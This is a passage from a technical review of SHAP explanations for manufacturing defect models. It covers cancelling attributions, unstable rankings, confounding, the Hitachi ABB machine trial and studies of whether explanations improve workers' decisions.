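The objection has more force than its critics allow, because an operator who sees a zero beside the clamp will probably conclude, wrongly, that the clamp doesn't matter for this part. The pressure's credit of 0.25 doesn't break SHAP's rule, though. The rule guarantees zero credit only for features that never change the output for any product, and the pressure does change it when the clamp is open. The SHAP values explain why the prediction is 1 and not the average of 0.75, and the distinction that Raskutti and colleagues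 draw between kinds of relevance supports this reading.

Huang and Marques-Silva also respond to the objection that a different definition of SHAP might avoid the problem. They report that their first experiments with one alternative, which replaces unknown features with fixed reference values, produced even more failures. They answer the complaint that the examples are artificial by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a theory. Létoffé and colleagues have since added examples in which the features are continuous and the output changes smoothly.

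Defenders also point to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent paper that credits it with contributing to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and call for researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that used SHAP. But if a separate test has confirmed a discovery, the discovery does not depend on SHAP being right, because the SHAP ranking only suggested what to test.

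An engineer can guard against a misleading SHAP value of zero by changing the reading in the model's input and checking whether the prediction changes. For the clamp, one extra prediction is enough to reveal the problem.

### Contributions that cancel

The clamp's SHAP value of zero is the average of +0.25 and −0.25. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) explains why such cancellation is possible. Knowing one more feature can raise or lower the estimated prediction, so a feature's contributions can have opposite signs. The leak example instead divided explained variance, which cannot fall when another reading becomes known, so its shares cannot cancel.

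Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but partial cancellation can occur whenever a reading raises the risk in some conditions and lowers it in others. SHAP interaction values can reveal it, so a low SHAP value with large interactions deserves a closer look. For the clamp, they split the SHAP value of zero into a main effect of +0.25 and an interaction of −0.25 with the pressure. The pressure has a main effect of +0.5 and the same interaction of −0.25.

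Averaging can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use for the product being explained. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model that switches between two formulas. Suppose a press handles equal numbers of steel and aluminium parts. The model predicts risk from pressing force alone for steel parts and from temperature alone for aluminium parts, adding 2 points for each degree above average. A steel part is then pressed at 10 degrees above average.

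The temperature makes no difference to this part's prediction, because the part is steel. But SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can become known, and in half of those orders the temperature becomes known before the material. The calculation then fills in aluminium half the time, and the estimate rises by 1/2 × 2 × 10 = 10 points. In the other orders, the material is known to be steel and the temperature adds nothing. The SHAP value for temperature is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5 points, so an operator might check a heater that has nothing to do with the flag.

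Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen with independent features and exact calculations, in any model that applies separate linear formulas in different box-shaped regions of its input. Boosted trees are a simple case, because their score is constant within each region. An engineer who knows which feature determines the formula can easily fix the problem by using only background data that shares the part's value for that feature. With only steel parts as background data, the temperature gets a SHAP value of zero.

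The method that Amoukou and Brunel propose, R-LOCO, is meant for cases where nobody knows the regions in advance. It works in four steps:

1. Train one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every product, record how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is missing.
3. Group products with similar records.
4. Use a group's average as the explanation for each product in it, and assign new products to the group with the most similar readings.

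In the press example, steel and aluminium parts should end up in different groups, with temperature important only for aluminium. However, the method requires training 100 additional models for a model with 100 features, and its scores measure lost accuracy, so they do not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. It also fails on the two thermocouples, because a model trained without one of them can use the other, so both would appear unimportant.

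### The same case, explained five times

Many SHAP programs estimate the values from random samples, so two runs on the same model and product can give different answers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Their main experiments used four datasets, on income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk, each with between 392 and 45,960 people. They trained five types of model (single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two neural networks) and explained each prediction five times. Each run used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's tutorials.

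The numbers changed little, but the rankings changed a lot. The table shows results for an FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks, using Kernel SHAP with randomly chosen background rows. The first column gives the share of people for whom the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. The second gives the share of pairs of runs in which the set of top three features differed.

| Dataset | Top feature changed | Top three differed |
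|---|---|---|
| German Credit (988 people) | 8% | 28% |
| Diabetes (392 people) | 11% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people) | 68% | 49% |

A small change in SHAP values can reorder features whose SHAP values are nearly equal. In one German case, the model gave a loan applicant a 94% risk of being a bad borrower. Two runs produced top-three lists of reasons with no feature in common, and the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh across runs. A confident prediction therefore did not guarantee a stable explanation, although explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more.

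More background rows usually helped but made the calculations take longer. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using the entire training set removed nearly all the variation. On German Credit, differences remained in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks even with the full training set. That dataset has 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, and the software sampled only about 1,000 of them.

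Choosing the background rows more carefully made less difference. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed for 62% of people when a method selected 100 rows to represent the whole dataset, down from 68%. K-means, which summarizes the data as 100 typical cases, made the runs agree much more closely, but often on a different explanation from the one calculated with the full training set. For the decision tree on that dataset, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, but in only 6% with randomly chosen rows. The typical cases need not match any real person, and they change what the prediction is compared with.

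Factories that use boosted trees can avoid most of this variation. Hwang and colleagues used sampling methods for every model to compare them fairly, but TreeSHAP does not sample coalitions, so it gives the same values each time for the same model and background data. The values vary again if someone draws a new background sample or switches to a neural network. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but hides the variation, because another seed could produce a different list.

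Retraining the model also changes the explanations, even for boosted trees. On the two smaller datasets, it generally changed them more than a new background sample did. A factory with few recorded defects may see the same effect when it updates its model, and an engineer could then mistake a new feature ranking for a change in the process. People can also manipulate explanations, for example by choosing background rows that make SHAP understate a feature's influence.

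Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the spread. Their sample report lists each feature's median SHAP value, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it was among the top three. A display could show only the features that reached the top three in at least four of five runs. The typical applicant in the German data had three such features, but the applicant with the 94% risk had none. Repeated runs can be slow, since one run over 9,000 people took about a day on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person.

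## Does SHAP identify what to change in the process?

To reduce defects, an engineer needs to know how changing a setting would affect them. SHAP describes a model trained on products made before any such change, so an engineer who relies on its values could adjust the setting in the wrong direction.

Suppose operators on the sensor-housing line raise the sealing pressure whenever the sealant looks poor, which happens for 200 of every 1,000 housings. At normal pressure 20% of these would fail, and the extra pressure halves that to 10%. The other 800 housings get normal pressure, and 1% of them fail. The factory records the pressure but not the quality of the sealant. A model trained on these records predicts a 10% risk at high pressure and a 1% risk at normal pressure, so the base value is 2.8%. For a housing sealed at high pressure, SHAP correctly attributes 7.2 percentage points of the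 predicted risk to the pressure. If an engineer therefore bans high pressure, the line's failure rate will rise from 2.8% to 4.8%.

Sealant quality is a confounder, meaning that it affects both a feature (pressure) and the outcome (failure). The model still works as a warning system because high pressure goes with failure as long as the operators keep their habit, but it cannot predict what will happen when they stop.

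### Prediction tasks and causal tasks

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues distinguish prediction tasks, which need only a stable correlation, from causal tasks, which require knowing what changing a feature would do. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, co-wrote the article. The researchers simulated subscription renewals for 10,000 customers, so they know the true effect of every feature and can compare it with the SHAP values from an XGBoost model.

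| Feature | Effect according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raises predicted renewal | None |
| Discount | Lowers predicted renewal | Raises it slightly |
| Advertising spend | Raises predicted renewal | None |
| Regional economy | Raises predicted renewal | Raises it |

The discount misleads for the same reason as the sealing pressure. Sales staff give large discounts to customers they expect to lose, and the data don't include how much each customer needs the product. Advertising spend misleads for a different reason, because the data include everything that influences it. The company advertises more to customers who use the product often or have recently upgraded. XGBoost favours simple models, and advertising spend summarizes usage and upgrades in one number, so the trees use it instead of those two variables.

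SHAP correctly shows the economy's effect on renewal because that feature is independent of the other features and of any unrecorded cause of renewal. This independence is uncommon in ordinary records, but an experiment can create it.

When the data include the confounders, Dillon and colleagues suggest double machine learning. One model predicts the feature of interest from its possible confounders, and another predicts the outcome from the same confounders. A third model then tests whether the parts the first two left unexplained are related. For advertising spend, this method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It would not help with the sealing pressure, even if the factory recorded sealant quality, because operators raise the pressure for every housing with poor sealant, which leaves no such housings at normal pressure to compare.

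### Moulding parts with known causes

An injection-moulding machine melts plastic and forces it into a mould. It then keeps up the pressure while the part cools and shrinks, a stage called packing. In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) ran one of these machines at 77 combinations of six settings and weighed the parts.

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
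|---|---|---|---|
| Injection speed (cm³/s) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| Cooling time (s) | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Packing pressure (bar) | 250 | 400 | 550 |
| Packing time (s) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mould temperature (°C) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Melt temperature (°C) | 220 | 240 | 260 |

In 64 of the combinations, all six settings were moderately above or below the middle. In another 12, one setting was at its highest or lowest value and the other five were in the middle. The last combination had every setting in the middle, which the researchers treated as ideal. They made 20 parts with each combination, 1,540 in all.

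The design makes the correlation between any two settings zero, so an engineer has much better grounds for reading the SHAP values causally than with ordinary production data. Its one weakness is that the researchers ran combinations with the same temperatures together to save time, so a slow change in the machine could have looked like an effect of temperature.

They trained a random forest and a small neural network to predict a part's weight from the six settings. The average errors were 0.0037 and 0.0051 grams, for parts that weighed about 12 grams. The test parts came from the same 77 combinations as the training parts, so these errors don't show how well the models would predict weights at new settings.

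The researchers then compared SHAP with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the model's prediction for one product changes as one feature takes different values and the others stay the same. For product i and feature j, the height of the curve at a value v is

ICE(v) = model(v for feature j, product i's values for the rest)

Averaging the ICE curves of many products gives a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of the feature.

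Muaz and colleagues ranked the settings for each part by absolute SHAP value and, for ICE, by the standard deviation of the curve's height over the five values each setting took in the experiment. When they had moved only one setting from its middle value, SHAP ranked that setting first, except for cooling time in the random forest. ICE ranked packing time first for every part, whichever setting they had changed. They found the same contrast when they used the random forest to predict flatness instead of weight.

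### Why this part, or which lever?

Muaz and colleagues conclude that SHAP identifies the correct cause and that ICE can lead an operator to change the wrong setting. They attribute the difference to interactions between settings, and the settings did interact. In the random forest, raising the packing pressure from 347 to 453 bar added 0.12 grams when the melt was at 220 °C but only 0.05 grams at 247 °C.

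The two rankings would differ even without interactions. Suppose each extra second of packing adds 0.2 grams and each extra 100 bar of packing pressure adds 0.04 grams, whatever the other settings are. The machine makes a part at 550 bar, with every other setting in the middle of its range. If the background parts' settings average to the middle of each range, the SHAP value is +0.06 grams for pressure and zero for packing time. The ICE curve rises by 0.4 grams over the full range of packing time and by 0.12 grams over the full range of pressure. SHAP therefore ranks pressure first, while ICE ranks packing time first.

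Both rankings are correct, because they measure different things. A setting's SHAP value is its contribution to the difference between this part's predicted weight and the average. The spread of its ICE curve measures how far changing the setting could move the weight. An engineer who wants to undo a fault needs the SHAP value. If the engineer can't undo the fault, as with a new batch of plastic, it may be more useful to know which setting can move the weight most. Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting packing time would bring the weight back, but they warn that it could spoil other qualities of the part.

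The ICE curves also show which setting changed, but taking their standard deviation discards that information. An engineer can recover it by comparing each curve's height at the part's actual setting with its height at the normal setting. In the example, the difference is 0.06 grams for pressure and exactly zero for the five settings that did not change. Scored this way, ICE would have identified the changed setting whenever the model predicted any change in weight.

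The test was easy because anyone could find the changed setting by comparing six numbers with their normal values. The 64 combinations in which every setting had changed are closer to a real fault, but they have no single right answer to check a ranking against. The researchers also left out the pressure and temperature readings from the machine's sensors. Those readings respond to the settings, so including them could have shifted credit away from the settings that caused the change. The experiment supports using SHAP to trace a deviation when the features are settings that engineers have varied independently, which is seldom true of ordinary production records.

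### Five methods that agree about invented products

*Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI Methods for Manufacturing Defect Prediction* (Marín Díaz, 2025) reports much more agreement between methods. The study explains an XGBoost model of 3,240 production records in five ways: SHAP, LIME, ICE curves, partial dependence plots and an importance score from the ELI5 software library. SHAP and ELI5 both rank maintenance hours, defect rate and quality score highest. The ICE and partial dependence curves show predicted risk rising with maintenance hours and with defect rate.

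These results don't contradict the moulding experiment, because they mostly concern the model's behaviour over many products. A feature that strongly affects many predictions will rank high on almost any global measure. The agreement was weaker on single products. In LIME's explanation of one product that the model classified as defective, downtime had the most weight, and the defect rate and quality score slightly lowered the risk. Marín Díaz judged the agreement by eye and left a proposed numerical comparison of the rankings to future work.

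The data are synthetic. They are "based on empirical industrial distributions", according to the abstract, but do not come from a real factory, as acknowledged in the limitations section. Nobody can therefore test whether reducing maintenance hours would change the number of defects. In a real plant, maintenance and defects might well be linked because faulty machines need more repairs, in which case cutting maintenance would lead to more defects. Agreement among five methods can't rule this out, since all five describe the same model.

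### A lower defect rate on paper

A retrospective test does not solve the problem, even with real data. Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 7,990 records from the moulding of car windscreen trim. They ranked 16 controllable features by mean absolute SHAP value and kept the top features, which together accounted for about 70% of the total. They then used averaged ICE curves to recommend a range for each of these features.

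Hong and colleagues tested the ranges on about 4,000 records kept out of training, selecting the products whose readings all fell inside the ranges. The defect rate was 1.00% among all the test products, 0.21% among those inside the ranges from an XGBoost model, and 0.13% among those inside the ranges from LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. The researchers describe this as a decrease in the defect rate.

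However, nobody had changed the machine. The 0.21% is 2 defects among 971 past products and the 0.13% is 3 among 2,317, so the result shows only that products inside the ranges had failed less often. By the same test, the harmful ban on high sealing pressure would look beneficial. The failure rate is 2.8% for all housings and 1% for those sealed at normal pressure, but the ban would raise the overall rate to 4.8%.

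Hong and colleagues tried three widths of range for each model, and the headline figures are the best results. Two of the XGBoost ranges lowered the defect rate only to 0.88%. Two of the LightGBM ranges contained no products, so they provide no evidence about the defect rate there, although the researchers took them as a sign that no defects occur.

### How Hitachi ABB chose two machines

Engineers at Hitachi ABB's semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, did change the process. Senoner and colleagues started with records of 1,197 production batches, or about 1.8 million transistor chips. A batch normally contains 25 wafers, thin slices of silicon that the plant cuts into 62 chips each. The records covered 3,614 parameters from 200 processes. To keep the real yields confidential, the company rescaled them from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best. The average score of 82.1 is therefore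 not the percentage of chips that worked.

The researchers trained boosted trees on 957 batches and tested them on the other 240. The predictions were off by 6.2 units on average, compared with 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. Much of the variation therefore remained unexplained.

An engineer improves a process rather than a single reading, so the researchers combined the SHAP values by process. They calculated the mean absolute SHAP value of each parameter j, written Φⱼ, and added these up for all the parameters in process k:

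process importance Θₖ = Σ Φⱼ

Dropping the signs before adding the SHAP values prevents opposite effects within a process from cancelling, but it can also exaggerate the process's importance. In the earlier example of two identical thermocouples with SHAP values of +30 and −27, their process would score 57 points for that product, although their combined effect is 3.

At Hitachi ABB, 159 of the 200 processes had an importance below 0.1. Process 25, an implantation step that adds impurities to the silicon to change its conductivity, had the highest importance, at 4.18. Process 166, an etching step that removes material from the surface, was second at 2.30. The company had agreed to test two changes, so the researchers focused on these two processes.

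The parameters in both were measurements that engineers could not set directly. The plant's engineers suggested that the readings depended on which machine had done the work, so the possible actions were to send all wafers to one machine or another. To compare the machines, the researchers took the n batches that each had handled, added up the SHAP values of the process's parameters for each batch, and averaged the totals:

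effect of a machine Ψ = (1/n) × Σ (sum of the process's SHAP values for one batch)

| Process | Machine | Average effect on predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation (25) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| Implantation (25) | QI614 | −11.42 |
| Implantation (25) | QI615 | +2.40 |
| Etching (166) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| Etching (166) | QP212 | +1.57 |
| Etching (166) | QP232 | −12.54 |
| Etching (166) | QP233 | −13.48 |

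The method chose QI615 and QP212. A parameter's SHAP values average roughly zero over the training batches, so QI615's small positive value implies that it had already handled about five batches in six. The plant's problem was with the batches that did not go through QI615.

Among the 240 test batches, those that went through both chosen machines scored 22.7 units higher than the rest. This is only a correlation, because the batches could also have differed in the other 198 processes.

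### The experiment on 24 wafers

Hitachi ABB then made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six. The groups went through different machines for the two chosen processes and identical machines for all the others.

| Group | Implantation machine | Etching machine | Scaled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 |
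| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 |

Changing both the etching and implantation machines raised the yield by 47.8 units, but almost all of the gain came from etching, which SHAP had ranked second. Changing only the etching machine added 47.5 units, while changing only the implantation machine added 12.4. The implantation change added just 0.3 units when the wafers also went through the better etching machine.

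Senoner and colleagues attribute the reversed order to how often the plant had used each machine. Process importance is an average over all past batches, and the poor implantation machines had handled more of them than the poor etching machines. So a process can account for more of a plant's past variation even if fixing it helps any one batch less.

They also say that the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 59.9 units, because a damaged chip can't be restored. But that would make the joint gain at least as large as the sum. If either machine can ruin a chip, the factory must replace both to save a chip that both would have ruined. The joint gain may be smaller because some chips survive one kind of damage but not both, or the result for implantation may be partly chance.

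After the experiment, the company's experts suggested that the two poor implantation machines tend to shed particles that make chips fail. They also suggested that one type of etching machine has a loading mechanism that scratches the wafer at four positions, a fault QP212 doesn't have. Engineers can inspect for particles and scratches, so they can test the causal claim without relying on the model.

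### How much did the changes gain?

The study's best-known result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, comes from comparing group 4 with the average past batch, not with the other three groups. On the scaled measure, group 4 scored 86.0 and the average past batch scored 82.1, but half of all past batches scored above 85.5. Six wafers with a yield of 86.0 would have been unremarkable before the change, so the 21.7% is a weak estimate of what the plant would gain.

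The 47.8-unit figure is a better test of whether the machines matter, but it is a poor guide to the benefit because, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment compared the machines with the worst estimated effects against those with the best. Normal production used a mixture of machines, and the good ones already handled much of the production.

All 24 wafers also came from one batch, and the paper gives only the average for each group, not the variation between wafers. If QP233 was working unusually badly that day, all 12 wafers that went through it may have been affected. The etching difference of 47.5 units is nearly four times the standard deviation of past batch yields, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain it. The implantation difference of 12.4 units is about one standard deviation, and much of it could be due to chance.

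### A second product

The company next applied the method to another transistor chip, whose yield was low for reasons its engineers did not understand. SHAP pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June, and the improvement lasted throughout the two months.

This evidence comes from normal production and covers far more chips than the experiment. However, no control group kept the old process, so anything else that changed around the start of July could have contributed. Hitachi ABB also picked this product because its yield was low, and an unusually low yield often recovers somewhat without any intervention. The study reports a statistically significant difference in yield between the two periods (p < 0.001), but this test does not identify the cause.

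### What simpler methods missed

Senoner and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the first product. One was the lasso, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. It kept only one parameter, from the implantation process, and dropped every etching parameter. An engineer who relied on it would have fixed the implantation machine and missed the etching machine, which mattered most in the experiment. Adding squared terms and interactions to the lasso revealed nothing further.

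The other was a single decision tree. Its splits suggested that QP233 had no negative association with yield, although this machine was behind the large losses in the experiment. But a random forest explained with SHAP led to the same two processes and two machines as the boosted trees.

For the second product, the lasso set all its coefficients to zero, even with the extra terms. Correlation analysis and expert knowledge, the company's usual tools, had not found the two etching processes either.

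These comparisons show the value of a model that can represent complicated effects, but they provide less evidence about SHAP itself. The paper does not report whether an ordinary importance score from the same boosted trees would have selected the same processes. It also does not report the most direct search, comparing the average yield of the machines within each process. That search might have worked too, since the yields of the test batches differed by 22.7 units depending on the machines.

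### Causes that the data cannot reveal

Senoner and colleagues say a main limit of their method is that it relies on correlations, so it cannot guarantee that a suggested change will work. They recommend asking process engineers for a plausible physical cause and then running an experiment, as Hitachi ABB did.

Second, the method cannot find a cause that never varies. Their example is an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature and so keeps producing defects. Every product in the data has the same temperature, so the trees cannot split on it. Replacing one product's temperature with another's doesn't change the prediction, so temperature's SHAP value is exactly zero. For the same reason, the method can't recommend a machine or setting that the plant has never tried, though a designed experiment can test one.

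The same problem occurs in a milder form when a cause varies only a little. Suppose each degree of oven temperature adds 10 points to a risk score, but the factory keeps the temperature within 0.1 degrees of normal, so temperature never contributes more than 1 point. A much weaker cause that adds 1 point per unit and varies by up to 5 units can contribute 5 points. Tighter control of a critical setting therefore lowers its SHAP ranking, and an engineer who relaxes the control because of that low rank could cause many defects.

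Some causes of defects vary but aren't recorded, such as poor material from a supplier and manual work, which Senoner and colleagues mention. The model can't predict the defects from such a cause if no recorded feature correlates with it. If a feature does, SHAP attributes the predicted defects to that feature instead, as it did with the sealing pressure when the sealant was poor and may have done with the serial number at SICK. Semiconductor plants can more easily avoid this problem because machines do most of the work and the records link each product to every step. The researchers expect the method to suit pharmaceuticals, petrochemicals and other highly automated production, and to perform worse where people do much of the work.

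### Research since the Hitachi trial

Comparable trials from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and recent research has put more effort into improving the diagnosis. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* that ordinary Shapley values are poorly suited to chip-making because they average over impossible routes through the plant, such as forming a pattern without etching it. They also object to comparing a wafer with the average of all wafers, since wafers made in the same lot share much of their history.

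Their alternative makes the readings known only in the order in which the plant took them. The credit for step i is

sᵢ = f(actual readings up to step i) − f(actual readings up to step i − 1)

Each term replaces the readings from all later steps with estimates, which come mainly from wafers that went through many of the same operations in the same lot. The credits still add up to the difference between the prediction and its starting point.

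When steps interact, a fixed order gives the later step all the credit for the combination. If the sensor housing goes through the hot oven first and humid air second, and the estimates come from the same 100 background housings as before, temperature gets 8 points and humidity gets 40. The method also doesn't necessarily trace a fault to its source. Changing an early reading doesn't change the estimates for later ones, so a late measurement can still get all the credit for an early fault, as in the leak example.

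Miyaguchi and colleagues applied the method to a sudden rise in one type of defect at a research plant in Albany, New York. They had 572 wafers, about half of them defective, and 23,498 kinds of measurement. Because the plant measures only a sample of wafers at each step, 94% of the values were missing. No single measurement clearly predicted the defect. When they filled the gaps with the lot-based estimates, their model caught 80% of the defective wafers, up from 75%. With so few wafers and so many possible explanations, a high score is a reason to inspect a process step before changing it.

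*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* pairs recommended machine settings with explanations. The experts who reviewed the explanations preferred rounded numbers, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section on what the values meant, and the researchers removed the raw SHAP values. These reviews helped make the advice clearer, but only a trial on the machine could show whether following it produces better parts.

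## Do explanations help workers judge the model's flags?

Heatmaps over product photographs helped workers at a Siemens factory decide when to trust a defect-detection model. SHAP charts of tabular data are closer to what an operator would see on a production line with many sensors, but in most experiments they have not made people's decisions more accurate.

### Good decisions and reported trust

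A good explanation leads operators to follow more of the model's correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. An operator who scraps a good part only because the model flagged it is overrelying on the model, while one who dismisses a correct flag is relying on it too little.

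Many studies ask people whether they trust the model instead of measuring what they do. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for example, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's reading of heartbeats. That doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong reading. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations, and that those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied. But satisfied nurses may be more willing to look at the explanations, and the researchers did not test whether the nurses understood them.

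People's opinions of explanations don't always show which ones are useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which offer no useful information. The actionable explanations significantly improved people's scores on the task, but in a survey, people might have rated both kinds as equally good.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

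*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured workers' decisions directly. Julian Senoner, who also led the Hitachi ABB study, and his colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with the available workers from one shift. Of the 56 who took part, 6 ran out of time and 2 approved every product, which left 48 for the analysis. They had an average of 13.8 years of work experience.

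Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, so the 48 workers made 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, with faults such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker could see a reference image of a faultless board and the model's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was.

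About half of the workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, which highlighted the areas of the photograph that differed from a faultless product. Because both groups saw the same scores, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the heatmaps.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives defective and faultless boards equal weight even though there were far more faultless ones:

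balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of defective boards rejected + share of faultless boards approved)

Guessing at random would give 50%.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

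The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not significantly change decision time. When the researchers repeated the task online with people who had no factory background, the gain was 6.3 points, so the benefit did not depend on expert knowledge of the boards.

Most of the gain came from workers accepting more of the model's correct predictions. The model's accuracy figures imply that it was right about 195 of the 200 boards, missed 2 defects and raised 3 false alarms. On average, workers who saw only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, while those who saw heatmaps overruled about 3. On the model's five mistakes, the heatmaps improved the average worker's result by only about half a board. The difference between 96.9% and 86.4% therefore depends on five photographs, and a model that made different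 mistakes might have given a different result.

Workers without heatmaps would have done better by following the model's score. They missed about 5 of the 28 defects on average, and the model had flagged most of those, so their main problem was relying on it too little. With heatmaps, 73.1% of the workers did better than the model alone, which they could do only by correcting some of its mistakes.

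The experiment had no group working without the model, so it shows only the value of adding a heatmap to the score. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that 14% of the boards were defective, more than workers would normally see. Both groups inspected the same boards, so the comparison is fair, but workers who see a defect once a week may respond differently to a flag.

### Radiologists with the same kind of help

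The researchers ran a second experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Again, one group saw a score and the other saw the same score with a heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
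| Correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Heatmaps improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, entirely by reducing false alarms. The share of healthy X-rays that the radiologists correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. But they overruled fewer of the model's mistakes, because the heatmaps made them agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still improved because the model was usually right.

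Senoner and colleagues do not explain why the radiologists differed from the factory workers in this respect. One likely reason is that a highlighted area on a circuit board is easier to check. The worker can compare it with the same spot on the reference image and see whether a component is missing. A lung lesion can be small and faint, and the radiologist has no picture of the same chest without the lesion to compare against.

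The model was also worse than the radiologists at finding lesions, missing two of the seven X-rays that had them. A heatmap may draw attention away from a lesion the model has overlooked. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports this effect in a simulated chocolate factory. Highlights on the real fault helped people, but when the highlights marked an intact area, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

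A third possibility is that the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% was due to chance. Judging by the accuracy figures, the model made only five mistakes on the X-rays too, and the researchers don't report a significance test for the drop.

### Why a SHAP chart is harder to check

The explanations at Siemens were image heatmaps, not SHAP values for sensor readings. Workers can look for a defect at the place a heatmap highlights, but SHAP values highlight conditions that the model associates with defects, and those conditions may leave no visible trace.

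For the flagged sensor housing, the operator can confirm the high oven temperature on a gauge but can't tell from the reading whether the heat damaged the seal. The explanation therefore looks the same whether the flag is correct or a false alarm. When dust on a circuit board causes a false alarm, the operator can easily recognize the error once the heatmap marks the dust.

### Fraud reviews and loan applications

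The best recent test of SHAP charts on tabular data comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on financial, income and health risks, one of which contained real transactions. Reviewers saw a model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, then decided whether the case was a risk. For comparison, they also reviewed cases without an explanation.

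The researchers tried eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. None reliably improved accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases. One version draws on background data, as SHAP software usually does. With it, the odds of a correct decision were 24% lower than without an explanation, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 47% lower to 9% higher. The results therefore show no sign of a benefit from ordinary SHAP values, though a small one remains possible.

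Some explanations made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Three of the eight versions, including the conditional method, raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. The background-data version had no clear effect on confidence.

The accuracy of the model's score mattered much more than the explanation. Reviewers were more likely to decide wrongly the further the score was from the truth. They may have relied on the wrong scores, or those cases may have been hard for people too.

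Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 lay users online to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases. Participants worked without AI, with a model's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. The researchers told those with AI help that the model was about 83% accurate, but chose the eight cases so that it was wrong on three.

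SHAP bar charts did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an application would have to change to get the opposite prediction, improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. In a factory, such an explanation might be that the model would not have flagged the housing at 175 °C. An operator could easily mistake this statement about the model for advice about the oven.

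In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, people were less accurate with SHAP or LIME explanations than with the raw data alone (cited in Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, *Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026).

### Changing people's minds

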